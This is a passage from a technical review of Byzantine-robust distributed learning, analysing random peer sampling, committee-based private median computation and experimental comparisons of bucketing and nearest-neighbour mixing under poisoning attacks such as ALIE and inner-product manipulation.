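Both calculations confirm the main claim that s needs to grow only logarithmically with n if the Byzantine fraction stays fixed. The network then sends on the order of n log n models per round, instead of the n² needed when every node contacts every other.

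### An expectation inside the probability

El Mrini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least p, the average expected squared gradient at any honest node is of order

√((b + 1)σ²/((s + 1)T)) + ((b + 1)/(s + 1)) G²,

if κ is of order b/(s + 1). The first term vanishes as training continues and the second is the floor. (Their theorem prints G³ in the last term, but the proof has G².)

The probability p covers only the sampling, and the bound still averages over the minibatches and over which peers each node draws.

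Markov's inequality turns the bound on the expectation into a statement about a single run. Suppose the samples stay within b with probability p = 99%, and that when they do, the average squared gradient has mean at most ε. The average then exceeds 25ε with probability at most 4%, so for any one honest node it stays below 25ε with an overall probability of at least 95%. Increasing p to 99.9% would hardly help, because most of the allowed 5% failure probability comes from applying Markov's inequality.

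The server version has a guarantee of the same form. With probability at least p, the average expected squared gradient is at most a floor of 165κ(σ²/K + 6G²), plus terms that shrink with the number of rounds and the step sizes. Unlike RPEL's floor, this one includes minibatch noise. Momentum can remove that noise in RPEL because every node computes a gradient in every round. But momentum relies on a worker's recent gradients, and a server that samples 41 of 10,000 workers per round contacts each one only about four times in 1,000 rounds. More local steps K reduce the noise but not the heterogeneity.

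### A condition that the experiments don't meet

RPEL's convergence proof also requires κ + 1/(s + 1 − b) < 1/6, although the theorem doesn't list this condition. Because there is no common model, the honest nodes' models must move closer together when they aggregate, and El Mrini and colleagues use the condition to ensure this.

Combined with the lower bound on κ, the condition requires b/(s + 1) to be below 1/8. Since b/(s + 1) is at least f/n, the proof doesn't cover a network with 20% Byzantine nodes, however many peers each node contacts. The limit falls to 1/15 with the coefficient for Gaucher and colleagues' Huber rule, the strongest proven coefficient described earlier. The sampling lemma still holds in these cases, but the convergence theorem doesn't follow from it.

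The experiments go far beyond this limit. All of them use NNM followed by the trimmed mean, against sign flipping, ALIE and inner-product manipulation:

| Data | Nodes | Byzantine | Peers | Rounds | Effective adversarial fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 200 | 0.44 |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 200 | 0.375 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 2,000 | 0.43 |

Accuracy on MNIST was high against all three attacks. On CIFAR-10 it came close to 75%, about the same as when every node contacted all 19 others. El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with fixed-graph methods, in which each node keeps the same neighbours throughout, using the same amount of communication. RPEL did better, especially when nodes had few neighbours, and its advantage was clearest for the honest node with the lowest accuracy. A node with mostly Byzantine neighbours keeps them on a fixed graph but draws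 new ones in the next round of RPEL.

Instead of using the lemma to choose b for these experiments, they simulated all the samples in a run several times and took the largest number of Byzantine peers in any one sample. This is practical but, as they acknowledge, doesn't come with a stated failure probability. In the first MNIST setting it gave b = 7, and a direct calculation shows that at least one honest node draws eight or more Byzantine peers in about 2.6% of runs.

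The same applies to their largest simulation, with 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, and 200 rounds. They conclude that 30 peers are enough to give every honest node an honest majority in every round. The chance that this fails for at least one node in at least one round is about 6%, and four more peers would bring it below 1%. A fixed graph would need neighbourhoods of more than 20,000 nodes to rule out failure for every placement of the attackers.

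### Random committees

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples for a different purpose. Its protocol computes an approximate coordinate-wise median over all n participants without a server and without revealing anyone's vector. It finds the median by repeated halving. In each step, participants report in encrypted form whether their value lies below a public threshold, and small committees add up the reports. The committees form a tree, and the one at the top publishes the total with random noise added for privacy.

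Every participant's value counts towards the median, so an unlucky draw of committee members doesn't change the share of false values. It could let a committee miscount or leak private data, but the cryptography prevents this as long as fewer than a quarter of each committee's members are Byzantine.

If a committee has m members and there are C committees, the tail bound and the union bound give a failure probability of at most

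C exp(−m D(1/4, f/n)).

The failure probability covers the whole run, regardless of the number of rounds, because the participants draw the committees once and reuse them. A bad draw therefore affects every round, which is one reason to require a very small failure probability. Touat and colleagues use 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion.

Committee size depends heavily on how close f/n is to one quarter. For 1,000 committees and this target, the bound gives about 375 members if 10% of participants are Byzantine, and about 4,700 if 20% are. Larger committees also require more communication. Touat and colleagues calculate that, to compute the median of a single number with a million participants, the busiest participant must exchange 146 gigabytes if 5% of participants are Byzantine, and 3.09 petabytes if 20% are.

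The calculation assumes a fair draw, but the seed-agreement protocol guarantees only that slightly more than two thirds of the seed's bits are random. An attacker who controls j of the other bits may multiply the failure probability by up to 2^j.

### Corruption after the draw

Touat and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts and can't change the choice later. The hypergeometric count depends on this assumption because it describes a random sample from a population whose Byzantine members are already fixed.

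If the attacker can corrupt participants after the draw, the failure probability may rise from one in a trillion to certainty, because anyone who knows the seed can work out who sits on which committee. In the example with 375 members per committee, 94 well-chosen corruptions can compromise the top committee, although the protocol is meant to tolerate 100,000 corruptions among a million participants.

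Drawing new samples in every round gives the attacker less time to exploit any one sample. El Mrini and colleagues note that RPEL tolerates changes in which nodes are Byzantine between rounds, since each new sample is independent of which nodes were Byzantine before. But the attacker must choose those nodes before the round's samples are drawn. If 10,000 nodes each sample 76 peers, an attacker who could corrupt 2,000 nodes after the draw could outvote at least 51 honest nodes in that round by corrupting 39 of the peers each one sampled.

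An adversary that only sees which workers were drawn does much less harm than one that can corrupt workers after the draw, because the deterministic rule already allows for any messages from corrupted workers. If the adversary can corrupt workers after the draw, a single sample is safe only if it contains more than 2f workers. When 20% of 10,000 workers can be corrupted, the sample needs 4,001 workers instead of 41.

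Attackers may also be able to influence the sample by choosing when to take part. Maric and Abbas consider workers that join a round of their own accord, each Byzantine worker with probability p_B and each honest one with probability p_H. The expected numbers of participants then give a Byzantine share of

f p_B / (f p_B + (n − f) p_H).

If 10% of workers are Byzantine and always available, while honest workers join one round in ten, Byzantine workers make up about 53% of participants on average. Maric and Abbas suggest skipping rounds with too few participants and limiting the influence of workers who take part unusually often. A server that chooses the sample itself can avoid much of the problem if honest workers usually respond when it contacts them.

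### Surviving a bad round

A method can limit the damage bad samples do instead of making such samples rare. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* does this by clipping gradient differences, so that even a Byzantine majority can move the model only a limited distance. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) also presents a clipping method, motivated by the risk that one round with a Byzantine majority can ruin the whole run.

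Allouah and colleagues object that the 2023 analysis requires all workers to take part in some rounds. If all workers take part in a given round with probability p′, the error floor is of order G²/p′, which is large when such rounds are rare.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) criticises clipping methods for needing large minibatches or full gradients. It also criticises the subsampling analysis for requiring samples too large to save much communication and for offering no protection once a sample has a Byzantine majority. In its own method, the server keeps the last momentum vector from each worker and aggregates the stored vectors together with the new ones. The aggregation rule then always receives vectors from the whole population, in which Byzantine workers are a minority, so the guarantee no longer depends on drawing a sample with an honest majority. However, many of the honest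 vectors are out of date.

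## What do experiments show about bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing?

In the most detailed direct comparison, models trained with NNM were usually more accurate than those trained with bucketing. Bucketing often improved on the same aggregation rule without pre-aggregation, but did worse under some attacks. The results depend heavily on bucket size, the share of Byzantine workers and the strength of the attack.

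### Bucketing against the plain rules

Karimireddy and colleagues first tested bucketing on MNIST, with buckets of two. They sorted the images by digit and cut them into equal pieces, one for each honest worker, so most workers held images of only one or two digits. They report the mean test accuracy over the last 150 rounds, averaged over three runs without momentum.

The first experiment had no attackers and 24 workers (20 according to the main text). Each digit had about half as many images as the one before, so the most common digit had about 500 times as many as the rarest. The test images had the same imbalance, so a model that recognises only the two most common digits can score about 75%, and one that recognises only the top three can score about 87%.

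The second test used balanced data and 25 workers, five of which carried out the mimic attack by copying one honest worker.

| Aggregation | No attackers, plain | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic, plain | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
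| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Centred clipping, which shrinks large differences from a guess much as the Huber rule does, did almost as well as plain averaging even without bucketing. Krum and the two medians improved a lot with bucketing, but none beat plain averaging in either test. Under the mimic attack, averaging gives the copied worker a weight of only 6/25.

The mimic attack is also a mild test of bucketing's main weakness, which is that the share of contaminated buckets can exceed the share of Byzantine workers. In this attack, Byzantine workers copy an honest worker's vector, so the average of a contaminated bucket does little harm.

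Krum's selections help to explain the gains. In a run with 20 workers and a few label-flipping attackers, plain Krum selected a Byzantine worker in almost every round. With larger buckets, it spread its selections more evenly across workers. The attackers had access to the whole training set, so their vectors were probably more alike than those of honest workers who each held examples of one or two digits.

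Karimireddy and colleagues also tried five attacks on 25 workers, and bucketing improved almost every rule under every attack, but some of these attacks were weak. In their inner-product manipulation attack, each attacker sent −0.1 times the honest average, so with five attackers the plain average would still be (20 − 0.5)/25 = 78% of the correct update. Their ALIE attack shifted each coordinate by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

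Buckets of two were chosen after a further test with 53 workers and centred clipping. Larger buckets made training converge faster, but buckets of two were good enough and still worked when nearly a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

### NNM against bucketing on handwritten digits

Allouah and colleagues compared the two methods under harder conditions. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, for 800 rounds with momentum. They drew each worker's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, a small value that makes the data very uneven across workers. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy.

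They ran five attacks with five random seeds each. As described earlier, the attackers optimised the strength of ALIE and inner-product manipulation (IPM) in every round. The next table gives each combination's lowest mean accuracy over the five attacks, and the attack that caused it:

| Aggregation rule | Plain | Bucketing, s = 2 | NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% (ALIE) | 36.1% (IPM) | 70.1% (IPM) |
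| Geometric median | 57.9% (sign flipping) | 39.8% (ALIE) | 75.3% (IPM) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% (IPM) | 42.8% (IPM) | 75.2% (IPM) |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% (sign flipping) | 42.8% (IPM) | 79.0% (ALIE) |

NNM has the highest figure in every row, and the choice of rule matters much less when NNM is used. Bucketing raises the lowest accuracy for three rules but reduces it for the geometric median.

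The two bucketed figures of 42.8% are identical because, with nine buckets and f = 4, the trimmed mean is the median.

For Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, NNM was best under every single attack. The geometric median gave more mixed results:

| Geometric median | ALIE | IPM | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Mimic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 65.6% | 93.9% | 57.9% | 96.9% |
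| Bucketing | 39.8% | 44.7% | 96.2% | 91.3% | 97.7% |
| NNM | 81.3% | 75.3% | 94.2% | 86.3% | 97.2% |

The plain rule beat NNM by almost 11 points under ALIE, and bucketing beat NNM under label flipping, sign flipping and mimic. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, the differences under label flipping and mimic could be due to chance. Those under ALIE and sign flipping are more than twice their standard error, so chance is a less likely explanation. An operator who expected only sign flipping would have some reason to choose bucketing with the geometric median. But operators usually can't know which attack to expect, which is why Allouah and colleagues emphasise the lowest accuracy.

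Bucketing did worst under the two attacks whose strength the attackers optimised. Under ALIE, it lowered the accuracy of the trimmed mean from 76.2% to 55.9% and that of the coordinate-wise median from 68.7% to 55.9%. Under mimic, every bucketed rule scored above 94%. The larger contaminated share probably explains much of this pattern, because it gives the attackers extra influence that an optimised attack can exploit. This explanation also helps reconcile the two papers' results, since Karimireddy and colleagues used weaker attacks and a smaller Byzantine share.

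The proven bounds only partly predict the experimental results. With four of 17 workers Byzantine, both bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) worsen the geometric median's bound, bucketing more so. NNM also ranked above bucketing in the experiments, but it raised the geometric median's lowest accuracy by 17 points in a setting where its proof doesn't guarantee any improvement. The bounds describe the worst possible inputs, which these attacks evidently didn't produce.

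Allouah and colleagues report similar results on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with three other aggregation rules, and on MNIST with full gradients. They also ran tests with six and eight Byzantine workers, where the limit on bucket size requires s = 1, so those tests compare NNM with the plain rules, not with bucketing.

### CIFAR-10 and the error in each round

On CIFAR-10, Allouah and colleagues trained a larger convolutional network for 2,000 rounds, with two to four Byzantine workers out of 17. They distributed the data less unevenly among workers than in the MNIST comparison, using Dirichlet parameters of 1 and 10.

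With two Byzantine workers running ALIE, NNM was far more accurate than bucketing. At the more uneven setting, bucketing with either the coordinate-wise or the geometric median ended near 10% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. Bucketing with Krum did better, but was less accurate than any rule with NNM and varied much more between runs. At the less uneven setting, the NNM combinations improved considerably, while bucketing stayed at 10% with the coordinate-wise median and barely reached 30% with the geometric median.

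The other four attacks did much less damage. Under label flipping, every combination reached a reasonable accuracy. In the less uneven setting, training with NNM was almost as fast as training without attackers, while training with bucketing was slower, especially with Krum.

Bucket size may explain some of this gap. Allouah and colleagues always used the largest size the limit allows, which is four when two of 17 workers are Byzantine. This choice follows the theorem for bucketing, but the method's inventors recommended buckets of two in practice. As calculated earlier, buckets of four make the geometric median's bound about three times worse than without bucketing, while buckets of two improve it slightly. The CIFAR-10 results with two attackers are therefore evidence against large buckets, and buckets of two might have done much better.

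In the same setting, Allouah and colleagues measured how far the aggregate was from the honest average in each round. With mᵢ for the momentum vector of honest worker i, m̄ for the honest average and R for the aggregate, they calculated

κ̂² = ‖R − m̄‖² / [(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖mᵢ − m̄‖²],

where the sum runs over the honest workers. This is the ratio that κ bounds, so κ̂² is comparable with κ, and κ̂ itself with its square root. Under both ALIE and inner-product manipulation, the curves for NNM were consistently lower than those for bucketing and also steadier.

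These measurements support the accuracy results because they show a larger error in the aggregation step itself. But κ must cover every possible input, so a ratio observed in training is only a lower bound on κ. The two methods also trained different models, so after the first few rounds they were aggregating different vectors, which may account for some of the difference between the curves.

### Stronger attacks and more Byzantine workers

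In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested plain, bucketed and mixed rules on MNIST with 20 workers. They used a much stronger form of inner-product manipulation, in which each false vector is 3(n − f)/f times as long as the honest average, or seven times as long with six attackers. They split half of the data evenly at random and the other half by label.

Bucketing failed when more than four workers were Byzantine, while the plain rules tolerated at least six and NNM remained accurate with nine. NNM therefore still ranks above bucketing here, but the plain rules now do too.

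The limit on bucket size predicts this failure. Wang and colleagues appear to have used buckets of two throughout, which are safe only with up to four Byzantine workers out of 20. With six, contaminated buckets form a majority in 35% of draws and exactly half of the buckets in another 52%. They would have been a majority in about 520 of the 1,500 rounds. A server that kept to the limit would have stopped bucketing with six Byzantine workers and done as well as the plain rule.

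A second test fixed the Byzantine share at 30% and increased the heterogeneity. Bucketing failed, as expected at that share. NNM improved the two medians and the trimmed mean when up to 60% of the data was split by label. Beyond 60%, accuracy with NNM declined, and above 80% the rules combined with NNM failed. NNM's advantage over the plain rules thus depends on how different the honest workers are.

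Wang and colleagues' own rule, TQ, named for its truncated-quadratic loss, performed best in both tests. TQ starts from an estimate, ignores every vector farther away than a threshold, and moves the estimate towards the rest. It repeats this ten times, and sets the threshold from the median and typical spread of the received vectors. A very distant vector has no influence, whereas in centred clipping it has a limited influence.

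The comparison between TQ and NNM used only one attack, which sends very long vectors, and TQ is well suited to it. Separate tests compared rules without pre-aggregation, with six of 20 workers Byzantine. TQ's lowest accuracy across six attacks was 93.4%, higher than the lowest accuracy of any other rule. It occurred under ALIE, where the Huber rule reached 95.1%. TQ's lead over NNM might be smaller, or disappear, under attacks such as ALIE, whose vectors lie close to the honest ones.

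The strength of an attack can also change which rule looks best. Karimireddy and colleagues recommended centred clipping, which did well against their weak inner-product attack. Wang and colleagues prove that centred clipping is equivalent to the Huber rule, which reached 80.2% against their stronger attack with six Byzantine workers, compared with 96.4% for TQ.

Benjamin and colleagues compared their method, FedSECA, with ten other robust aggregators under seven attacks on three datasets. They found that existing aggregators failed under at least some attacks, particularly strong ones. Their setting has few participants and almost as many attackers as honest workers, which is difficult for any method. The result is also a reason for caution about NNM's lowest accuracies on MNIST, which cover only five attacks and could be lower under a sixth.

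Allouah and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared bucketing with NNM using 17 and 20 workers, respectively. Bucketing varies most between random draws when there are few workers, so its randomness should matter most in experiments of this size. The two methods may rank differently with thousands of workers.

### Separating the effect of randomness

Allouah and colleagues write that the additional randomness in bucketing "hinder[s] empirical performance". Their experiments can't establish this, because bucketing and NNM differ in several other ways. In the MNIST comparison, the differences were:

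| | Bucketing, s = 2 | NNM |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors passed to the rule | 9 | 17 |
| Vectors the rule can't trust, at most | 4 (44%) | 4 (24%) |
| Received vectors in each average | 2, or 1 in the last bucket | 13 |
| How the server groups vectors | at random | by distance |

The number of vectors in each average may matter most. Averaging 13 similar vectors can reduce the honest workers' disagreement much more than averaging two. The server can use such large groups only because it chooses them by distance. If it instead averaged each honest vector with 12 others picked at random, the group would exclude all four of the Byzantine vectors in only one of every 1,820 draws on average.

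The variation between seeds doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling either, because seeds can also affect the initial model, the division of the data and the minibatches. Under inner-product manipulation, the bucketed median's accuracy had a spread of 21 points, compared with 9 for the mixed median. But the plain trimmed mean, which involves no shuffling, also had a spread of 21 points under label flipping.

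The reported MNIST accuracies are also the highest that each run reached. A real server would need clean test data to identify the model with that accuracy, and the reported figure would not show whether the run later collapsed. Taking the maximum also favours methods whose accuracy fluctuates, so if bucketing is less stable, these figures may overstate its performance. Karimireddy and colleagues average accuracy over the last 150 rounds, which is closer to what a server would get by stopping at the end.

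Allouah and colleagues define the search for the best attack strength in terms of the server's output, which under bucketing depends on a random permutation. If the search used the server's own permutation, the attackers effectively knew it before they acted. Bucketing might do better against attackers who had to choose the attack strength without knowing the permutation.

A more direct test would compare bucketing with a permutation drawn once at the start against bucketing with a new permutation in every round. Both versions would use the same bucket size, aggregation rule, data, initial model and minibatches, and the test would be repeated with many starting permutations. Up to four of the 13 honest workers would share a bucket with an attacker throughout training if the buckets were fixed, while reshuffling would put each honest worker with an attacker in about 24% of rounds. If reshuffling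 raised the average accuracy or reduced the difference between runs, the new draws would be helping.

That comparison would still combine two effects, because reshuffling makes the buckets both varied and unpredictable. A fixed round-robin schedule could separate them. With 17 workers, it would have 17 rounds, each with eight pairs and one worker left over, and every two workers would share a bucket exactly once. The bucket sizes would be the same as in random bucketing and the buckets almost as varied, but without randomness. If the schedule did as well as random bucketing against attackers who ignored the grouping, variety would be enough. Repeating the test with attackers who knew the schedule would show how much unpredictability adds.

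To measure the variation within a single round, a researcher could save the received vectors and aggregate them under a thousand different permutations. The errors would differ only because of the permutation, and they could be compared with NNM's single error on the same vectors. This would take much less computation than training a thousand models and would show how often bad permutations occur on realistic gradients, although only full training runs can show whether later rounds correct the resulting errors.
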